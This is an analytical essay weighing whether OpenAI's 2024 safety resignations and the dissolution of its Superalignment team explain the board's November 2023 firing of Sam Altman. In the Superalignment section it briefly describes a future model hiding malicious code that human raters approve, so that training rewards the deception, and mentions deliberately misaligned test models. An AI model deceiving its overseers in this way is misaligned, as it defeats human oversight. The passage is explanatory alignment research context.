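# OpenAI's 2024 safety departures as evidence about why its board fired Sam Altman in 2023

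## Why did OpenAI's board say it fired Sam Altman in November 2023?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder, and announced that he had not been candid with them. By the following Tuesday night he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

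In 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist and many of its safety researchers resigned, and the company dissolved the team working on how to control AI smarter than humans. Commentators concluded that the board had fired Altman over safety. Because that is a claim about the motives of the four board members who fired him, the fairest place to start is with what they and the people around them said before the departures could influence how anyone interpreted the firing.

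### The board and its powers

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that building such systems turned out to cost far more than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 the founders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take investors' money. Microsoft became the largest investor by far, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the for-profit company.

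The directors' duty was therefore to a mission rather than to shareholders, and the independent directors held no equity. The bylaws let a majority remove a fellow director without notice, and the charter let the board halt the company's work on AGI. OpenAI's founders had designed the board so that it could fire the founder of a business worth about $86 billion without telling its main backer, which most boards would not consider doing.

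OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever joined these three outsiders in voting to fire Altman, which made four votes out of six.

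Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and that funded early research on the long-term dangers of AI. So outsiders found a safety motive plausible before anyone had produced evidence for one.

### Friday to Tuesday

At noon in San Francisco on the Friday, Altman joined a video call that Sutskever had arranged. Every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told Altman he was being fired. Duffy and Madhok's *OpenAI's wild week. How the Sam Altman story unfolded* puts the public announcement about half an hour later. Microsoft reportedly had a few minutes' warning.

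OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, and that the board no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but meant to keep him at the company, though he quit within hours.

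By Sunday Altman was back at headquarters with a guest badge, negotiating his return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was reportedly mediating, but the talks failed. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, and the board then bypassed her and appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Soon afterwards Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group at Microsoft.

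In a letter on Monday, employees called for every director to resign and for Altman and Brockman to return. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". About 500 people had signed by the morning and more than 700 of roughly 770 by the afternoon; The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of the day. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired three days earlier.

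The directors had not told the staff why they fired Altman, so the letter is poor evidence of their reasons, though it is good evidence of how little support they had. The signatories also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's absence put the sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it. The other members would be Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee".

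### Three explanations

The directors said so little that everyone else supplied reasons for them. Most of what people have proposed, then and since, falls under one of three headings:

- The safety explanation: disagreement over how carefully to develop and release AI was a main motive for the firing.
- The candor explanation: the main motive was the directors' belief that Altman did not tell them the truth, on safety reviews among other matters.
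- The management explanation: the main motive was conflict over Altman's treatment of executives and over control of the company.

The board said from the start that it fired Altman for a lack of candor, and press reports the same day added disagreements over safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) cited one anonymous person "with direct knowledge of the matter", who described clashes between Altman and directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its potential harm. Sources told the journalist Kara Swisher much the same. The following Wednesday, Michigan Public's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023) gave "apparent differences" over safety and product releases as the cause without citing a source.

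The coverage rested on less evidence than its volume suggests. On the Monday, the South China Morning Post repeated Bloomberg's sentence about the clashes almost word for word, but attributed it to "people" where Bloomberg had cited one person. The Information separately reported that employees had argued about whether the company was developing AI safely enough, but those arguments don't establish the board's reasons. It linked them to the board through a staff meeting after the firing, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or "hostile takeover". Some of those present took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was selling products too fast.

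Sutskever's statement is the closest thing to an on-the-record safety motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus* reports that he denied the firing was a coup and said, "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which he defined as building AGI that benefits all of humanity. This may be a complaint about speed, but it also repeats a stock phrase that appears nearly unchanged in the firing announcement. A director who thought Altman was a liar or a bad manager could have used that phrase just as sincerely.

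Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees on Saturday that the decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. But Lightcap was not a director, and he was among the executives pressing for a new board that weekend.

Shear's denial is stronger evidence, because he had asked the directors. In a postscript to his first message as interim chief executive, Shear (2023) wrote that he had looked into the reasons for the firing before he accepted the job. He reported that the directors had not fired Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasons were completely different. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

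The main reason to be cautious about Shear's statement is his position. He had held the job for less than a day, knew what the directors had chosen to tell him, and needed to calm staff and investors who feared that the board wanted to stop selling products. Some readers also pointed to the word "specific". They argued that Shear would have left it out if safety had played no part, so he must have been leaving room for a general worry. They may be right, but one adjective in a postscript written at one in the morning is weak evidence, and their argument doesn't account for the second half of his sentence. Shear also said in a later interview that he saw no significant difference between Altman and the board about the dangers of AI or how soon they might arrive.

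However, a person familiar with the deliberations told reporters that Shear had won the directors over because he took the threats from AI seriously. The directors evidently wanted a cautious successor, but that doesn't show why they fired Altman.

When she resigned at the end of the month, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work". A week later she gave the Wall Street Journal an interview. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarized her as saying there that the reason for the firing was a lack of trust, not AI safety. Toner is the best witness of the three because she cast one of the four votes. But she was also under attack at the time. The investor Vinod Khosla had publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective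 altruism'" for endangering the benefits of AI, and denying any wish to slow the company down was the obvious defence.

The management explanation emerged more slowly, though Bloomberg's first report included parts of it: Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars for a separate chip venture, Sutskever and his allies disliked his using OpenAI's name to raise money, and Sutskever had lost some of his responsibilities a month before the firing. In December, the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* reproduces a passage from the Post's report in which they called him psychologically abusive and accused him of pitting employees against each other. The Post's two anonymous sources considered these complaints a key factor in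 the board's decision, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*.

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had raised her concerns with the directors. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) covers that report and her denial that she had a role in the firing. Sutskever had also written a memo, which he sent to the directors. The public did not see it for a long time.

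### The WilmerHale review

Shear had promised an independent investigator and "a full report". On 8 December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary.

OpenAI wrote in its summary of WilmerHale's findings that worries about "product safety or security" had not led the old board to fire Altman, and neither had the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. OpenAI attributed the decision to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also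 found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

Two other findings received less notice. The lawyers judged that the 17 November announcement had accurately given the board's reasons, which in effect endorses the candor explanation as an account of what the directors believed. They also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges", which gives some support to the management explanation. None of the lawyers' findings supports the safety explanation.

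There are reasons to be cautious about this summary. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and the same announcement declared full confidence in him. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a finding that the dispute was personal and had no bearing on the safety of its products. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary never explains what caused the loss of trust.

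No one can check the summary against a full report. Tech Brew, relaying a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that the review never produced a written one. Altman recalled that the incoming directors had heard the details orally, but a person involved disputed even that. When the summary came out, OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not published the investigation report, which implied that one existed.

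The summary is still useful evidence, because on the central point it agrees with Toner, who had no reason to help Altman and had said the same thing three months earlier. The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, since both sides had motives, though different ones, for playing down safety. But if the simple safety explanation is right, and the board fired Altman to slow the company down, then the lawyers and one of the four directors both got the reason wrong or hid it.

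### A misreported safety review

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint deployment safety board that reviewed OpenAI's models for risk before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that three enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's leading model, had been through safety review and been approved. Toner looked into it and found that only one had.

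A director could be alarmed that two features of a powerful model had no approval, or that the chief executive had told the board something untrue, and most directors would presumably feel some of each. Safety and candor are hard to separate for a board whose whole purpose was to oversee the development of AGI, because it could judge the company's caution only by what management reported. A director could honestly say that there had been no disagreement about safety, since nobody had argued that the features should skip review, and also that she no longer trusted the company to be safe. Shear's postscript and WilmerHale's phrase about "product safety" are both consistent with a director holding those two views.

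Changing the facts a little shows how the safety and candor explanations differ. Suppose Altman had told the directors truthfully that two of the three enhancements lacked approval and that he meant to release them anyway. If their concern was safety, they would have had much the same grievance, but most of it would disappear if their concern was candor. Now suppose he had misled them just as badly about something unrelated to AI risk. Directors concerned about candor would have been just as angry, while those concerned about safety would have been much less so.

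Something like the second case seems to have happened. In a May 2024 podcast interview, after the departures had begun, Toner listed things Altman had withheld from the board or misstated. According to the transcript in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said he gave inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". But she also complained that he hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment vehicle, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that presented the rival laboratory Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Although the paper was about safety, she objected to the lying and the attempt to remove a director who was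 supposed to be supervising him.

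## What happened to the Superalignment team?

Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman, led the Superalignment team at the center of the later dispute, together with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, four months before the firing, and dissolved it in May 2024, six months after. The timing of any resource shortage matters as well as its severity, because if OpenAI was already denying the team resources it needed before November 2023, Sutskever had a safety grievance when he voted to fire Altman.

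### The task and the deadline

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that launched OpenAI's team, Leike and Sutskever wrote that AI much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They also wrote that OpenAI had no way to control such a system.

Leike explained why in an interview with Wiblin, the head of research at the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by asking people which of two answers they preferred and adjusting the model toward the preferred ones. This works only while people can tell which answer is better. If a future model hides something malicious in an enormous program it writes, a human rater may approve the program, and the training then rewards the deception.

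The team's plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align its smarter successors. The first such system would itself have to be trustworthy, so the team set out to:

- train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, by having other AI systems help them find the mistakes, and by studying how models carry lessons from easy tasks over to hard ones;
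- search automatically for bad behavior, and for signs of it inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that the tests caught them.

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to succeed. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that after two years the team should know which techniques could align its automated researcher, and that after three it should have mostly finished building it. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85 percent. A play-money prediction market gave a 15 percent chance of the team meeting the harder goal of success within four years.

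The team started with about 20 people. It inherited the half of an older alignment group that studied problems future models would pose. The other half had worked on aligning OpenAI's current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work spread across product teams and came to occupy more than a hundred people. So by mid-2023 OpenAI had already broken up one alignment group and moved part of its work to product teams, and Leike described this to Filan without complaint.

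### Twenty percent of what?

In its launch post, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Many people remember this as a pledge to give the Superalignment team a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which is wrong or at least doubtful on three points.

The 20 percent pledge applied to a fixed amount of compute. Leike told Wiblin that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI could use in July 2023 plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. This was a huge amount, as he said, but it would not grow as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the team's share of the company's total would fall to 2.5 percent by the fourth year, even if the team received 20 percent of the July 2023 amount every year.

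OpenAI also set no schedule for providing the computing power. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise.

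It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it expected "many teams to contribute". When Wiblin remarked that the new team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike corrected him, saying that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another group might be better at running a method at scale and might use much of the compute. OpenAI made the same argument a year later, and its critics took it for an excuse invented after the fact. They were wrong on this narrow point, because Leike had made the argument within weeks of the launch.

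He also told Filan that the team still had to work out how to use the compute well and might need much less than 20 percent, or much more. The plan called for the most compute later, once there was an automated researcher to run, so a small allocation in the first year would prove little. It would be more damaging if OpenAI's leaders refused requests for compute that the team was ready to use.

### What the team received

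About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

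Murati had taken her own complaints about Altman to the directors, which makes it harder to sort OpenAI into a safety camp that opposed him and a commercial camp that backed him.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage of compute had stymied its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's six sources were all anonymous, and some may have been angry about losing their team. But six is a large number for a group of about 25, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, quotes a TechCrunch report in which someone from the team made the same complaint, saying that managers often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. This person may also have been one of Fortune's sources. Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, made the complaint under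 his own name. He told the Senate that September that the leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Nobody published a figure until April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary doesn't specify whether this was a share of the July 2023 compute or of the larger amount OpenAI had later, and it includes no response from OpenAI. Either way, the figure is far below what readers of the launch post would have expected. But it matches the least generous schedule that Kahn's source thought possible, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise as worded.

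### What Leike wrote when he resigned

Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May 2024, two days after Sutskever announced his own departure. The next day, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X, which thezvi reproduces in full. Reporters mostly quoted two of them, but the full thread contains several complaints, which don't all cover the same period.

In a brief complaint about resources, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months, that it was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and that the research was getting harder to do. He gave no amounts and did not mention OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. On its own, this is a milder charge than the one Kahn's sources made four days later.

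Leike also wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He listed alignment, security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), confidentiality and societal impact. Most of these were other teams' jobs, so giving Superalignment more chips would not have resolved his complaint about how the whole company divided its attention. He wrote that he was worried OpenAI was not on course to solve these problems, and that it had to become "a safety-first AGI company".

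Leike's most quoted line is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said this had been going on "over the past years", a different period from the one he gave for the compute shortage. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) described this as a fight over "core values" that came to a head that week, but Leike wrote "priorities" and didn't date the breaking point.

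He had joined OpenAI in early 2021, so "the past years" must include time before the firing. This is the best evidence in the thread that the disagreement over safety was an old one. But in the summer of 2023 he told Wiblin that the compute pledge showed OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem", and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to make it. He was recruiting at the time and had good reason to sound optimistic, and the day after he quit he had reason to judge the earlier years more harshly. He could also have meant both statements, since a head of alignment may think his company neglects safety in general and still be delighted that it has promised him a large amount of computing power.

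He did see commercial pressure coming. He told Filan he was frightened by a situation in which a company has a model that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and waiting would lose the company a billion dollars a week. But he was talking about what might happen with a future system, and he did not say that OpenAI was already behaving this way.

In his thread, Leike doesn't mention the November 2023 firing or the board, doesn't name Altman, and accuses nobody of lying. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, made the connection the same day, writing that both departures followed months of speculation about the firing and that safety had clearly been a point of contention on the board. Leike may have agreed with them. Departing employees had strong financial reasons to be careful, so we can infer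 little about what he thought from his silence. But nobody can cite his resignation statement as testimony about why the directors acted.

### How OpenAI answered

Bloomberg broke the news of the dissolution on the same Friday. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals. OpenAI also said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn reports that OpenAI told the remaining members only after Leike had announced his exit that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

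Both accounts can be true if managers had started moving people before they told everyone. If OpenAI began breaking up the team in April, its leaders may have left partly because they were losing it. If OpenAI acted after they resigned, it may simply have decided not to replace them.

There is a serious argument for integrating safety work into other teams. Google and Meta had broken up their own safety and responsibility teams and said that such work belongs throughout a company rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team gets resources and a say in decisions. OpenAI's own history supports both sides. The work that moved from the old alignment group to the product teams did flourish, but those teams wanted it because it made ChatGPT better. Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, and a product team has much less reason to use its compute on that.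 But Superalignment hadn't secured the compute as a separate team either.

Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models. He had left OpenAI by late August 2024, when *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had left. OpenAI later set up a mission alignment team, which it also disbanded, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web dates the disbanding to February 2026.

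Altman quickly replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. On Saturday Brockman posted a longer reply, signed by him and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted a framework for assessing the dangers of new models. They promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) highlighted the most concrete part of the reply, that they did not yet know when future models would meet their safety bar and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

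Neither Altman nor Brockman disputed Leike's claim about compute, and their joint statement doesn't mention compute, the pledge or the Superalignment team. Kahn read the statement as a sign of a shift toward testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on later ones. If Kahn was right, Altman and Brockman were defending the priorities that Leike had resigned over.

OpenAI addressed the pledge only when senators asked about it that summer. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked whether the company would honor it and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company. In a 1 August post quoted by NDTV, Altman described the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

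This is a different promise from the one OpenAI made in 2023. Leike had said that other teams might use the compute, but they were to use it on aligning superintelligence. In the launch post, OpenAI had described the new effort as an addition to its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Once the pledge covers all safety work, the computing power OpenAI uses to stop people from misusing ChatGPT can count toward it, and the company could meet the target without devoting any more computing power to aligning superintelligence.

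### Before and after the firing

Nobody has publicly dated any refused request for compute. The sources give only rough periods, most of them after the firing. Leike's "past few months" covers early 2024 and perhaps the end of 2023. Saunders resigned in February 2024, so any refusals he saw while on the team came before then. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after Altman's clash with the board in November 2023. The sixth disagreed, saying the team had faced them from the beginning.

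Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the firing, and Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The 2024 compute shortage may therefore be partly a result of the firing, in which case it can't also be the reason the board fired Altman.

The evidence about 2024 is good, but much less is known about 2023. In 2024, OpenAI broke up the team it had set up to prevent a catastrophe, with three of the team's four years still to run. Its leaders had repeatedly refused the team compute, and Leike, the head of alignment, had resigned over the company's priorities. In 2023, OpenAI made a grand promise without deciding how to measure it, and Leike later wrote that safety had been losing ground for years. But when the directors voted to fire Altman, the team was only nineteen weeks old and can hardly have been through more than two quarterly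 budgets. Only one anonymous source says that OpenAI refused the team compute before the vote. If that source is right, Sutskever was the director most likely to have known, because he co-led the team.

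## Why did the chief scientist leave, and what does his exit show about his vote?

Of the four directors who fired Altman, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI, so only he could resign from the company in 2024. Any argument that uses the departures to explain the firing therefore depends on him. His exit would suggest that he had voted against Altman over safety six months earlier if he left because OpenAI was neglecting it, but he has given two reasons for leaving and mentioned safety in neither. He also changed sides within three days of the firing.

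### From the firing to the resignation

When Sutskever told Altman on 17 November 2023 that he was fired, he badly misjudged how the staff would react. He later testified about that weekend in a lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025, he said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In court on 11 May 2026, he said he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

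By Monday Sutskever had said publicly that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had signed the employees' letter. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, even though he was still a member of it. He then voted to reinstate Altman.

Sutskever explained his turnaround on Altman in court: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He also testified that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI (Slashdot, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*).

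Sutskever's regret about the firing does not necessarily mean he thought he had been wrong about Altman. In the deposition, he confirmed that he had thought Altman should go, and that his memo to the directors, which accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, had stated his view at the time. He criticized the process as "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Sutskever could have thought Altman dangerous and still supported his return. By Monday, the likely alternative was Altman at Microsoft with most of OpenAI's staff and no nonprofit board above him, and a director worried about safety could reasonably have preferred to have him back. A director who thought Altman a liar but loved the company could have preferred that too, so we can't tell from the reversal which of these Sutskever was.

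Sutskever lost his board seat in the settlement. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) quotes a blog post from the time of Altman's return, which said the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Those discussions seem to have achieved little, because Kahn's sources said Sutskever stopped working there after the firing. Other people speculated about what had alarmed him. Fortune (2023) reported that November that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase among people who follow AI.

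### His stated reasons

Sutskever announced his resignation on X on 14 May 2024. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, the research director replacing him as chief scientist. He said his next project was "very personally meaningful" to him. Altman replied that Sutskever was "a dear friend" and one of the greatest minds of their generation.

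The next day, reporters interpreted the same post differently. Fortune (2024) took it to suggest that safety concerns were not his reason for leaving. Moon (2024), in *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, quoted his praise for the company right after describing the firing as an attempt to remove Altman "over safety concerns".

His expression of confidence is hard to take at face value. Six months earlier he had sent the directors a memo against Altman and another against Brockman, yet his post endorsed both men by name. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been polite, as most people are when they leave. Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he resigned the same week. Sutskever could have done so too, to a larger audience, but did not. The lack of public criticism is only weak evidence against the idea that he left over safety, because the company had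 nearly collapsed the last time he acted against Altman.

Seventeen months later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Sutskever, who was under oath, why he had left. Sutskever answered that he had "a big new vision" and that "it felt more suitable for a new company". Molo then asked about his shares, so Sutskever never had to explain why a new company was more suitable. He might have wanted more compute, freedom from product deadlines, or a company that Altman did not run. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* attributes the new company to years of tension and doubts about Altman's leadership. That may well be right, but Sutskever did not say so in his answer.

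In court in May 2026, Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". This is the closest he has come to giving a safety reason for leaving, but it only confirms that he valued the work. Piedmont Exedra does not report that he gave the team's treatment as a reason for resigning. He may have resigned because he expected the team to be disbanded, but he has not said so publicly.

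### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, about five weeks after he resigned, Sutskever announced a company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He presented it as a laboratory with a single product, a safe superintelligence, and promised to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. This implicitly criticized OpenAI and echoed the complaint Leike had just made. But when Molo asked him in 2025 about SSI's purpose, Sutskever did not mention safety. He said it was "to do a new and different kind of research" and that he had a new idea he wanted to try.

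SSI has had no trouble getting resources. By late 2025 it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with Google and Nvidia among its backers, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. Sutskever became chief executive when his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports a July 2026 deal for access to Nvidia hardware. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and said the company might soon reveal its first product.

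People who think he left over safety point to SSI's name and its promise about commercial pressure. That is reasonable, because a researcher indifferent to safety would not have founded this company. But SSI is also trying to build the technology that he and Leike had warned could lead to human extinction, and he evidently did not think everyone should slow down. CTech calls SSI one of the most secretive AI startups in the world, so outsiders can't tell how much of its effort goes into making the system safe rather than powerful.

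### Safety, an untenable position or a research idea

Fortune (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who taught Sutskever in Toronto, as saying that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted significant resources spent on it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, didn't. OpenAI's refusal of compute requests from the Superalignment team supports this account, and Hinton knew Sutskever well. But Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and even a real disagreement over resources may not be why Sutskever resigned.

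Sutskever's testimony also makes it hard to date the quarrel to the team's shortage of compute. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, and had waited because too many directors were friendly with Altman. By his account, then, he was discontented by November 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI set up the Superalignment team. He may have had older worries about safety, but a broken promise to the team can't be what first made him consider removing Altman.

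His position after November 2023 would probably have led most people to leave, whatever they thought about AI risk. He had tried and failed to fire his boss, had lost his board seat, and had apparently stopped doing his job. He has never given this as his reason, and relations had not broken down completely. He estimated in the deposition that he last spoke with Brockman around the middle of 2024 and with Altman some months after that, when he was already running SSI. Still, it's hard to imagine him returning to his old role under Altman.

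The explanation with the most direct evidence is that Sutskever left to pursue a research idea. He mentioned a new project on the day he resigned, announced a company within weeks and gave the same explanation under oath the following year. But this explains what he left to do better than why he could not do it at OpenAI. To pursue the idea there, he would have needed the support of a chief executive he had tried to remove, and compute from managers who had been refusing his team's requests.

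Sutskever most likely left because he had a research idea he wanted to pursue and no realistic way to pursue it at OpenAI after the failed firing. Frustration over safety may have contributed, but his words and conduct can be explained without it. He would have had the same reasons to leave by May 2024 if he had voted against Altman purely because he thought Altman lied, so his resignation does little to show why he voted as he did.

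### A witness with $7 billion at stake

Sutskever has a large financial stake in OpenAI, which affects how far to trust his explanation. At the deposition he confirmed that he still owned the stake and that its value had risen since he left, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. Musk's lawyers argued that the stake might influence his testimony, The Logic reported, and the court ordered him to disclose it. He resisted, calling the order "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his financial privacy. In May 2026 he told the court that the stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November.

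Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to the nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Sutskever held $7 billion in OpenAI shares, so he had an obvious reason not to help Musk. If he had testified that he left because OpenAI had given up on safety, he would have supported Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its mission. The reason he gave, "a big new vision", did OpenAI no harm. It also suited him as the founder of SSI, since investors would presumably rather back a man with a new idea than one whose old employer had pushed him aside. This part of his testimony should therefore be given considerably less weight.

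Sutskever's legal fees matter less than his stake because they would be tiny by comparison. Asked whether OpenAI was paying them, he said, "I think that's probably the case", explaining that he didn't know who else it would be. He had received no bills, and he denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire his lawyers. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and executives in cases about their time there, so the payment wouldn't show that OpenAI was buying favorable testimony.

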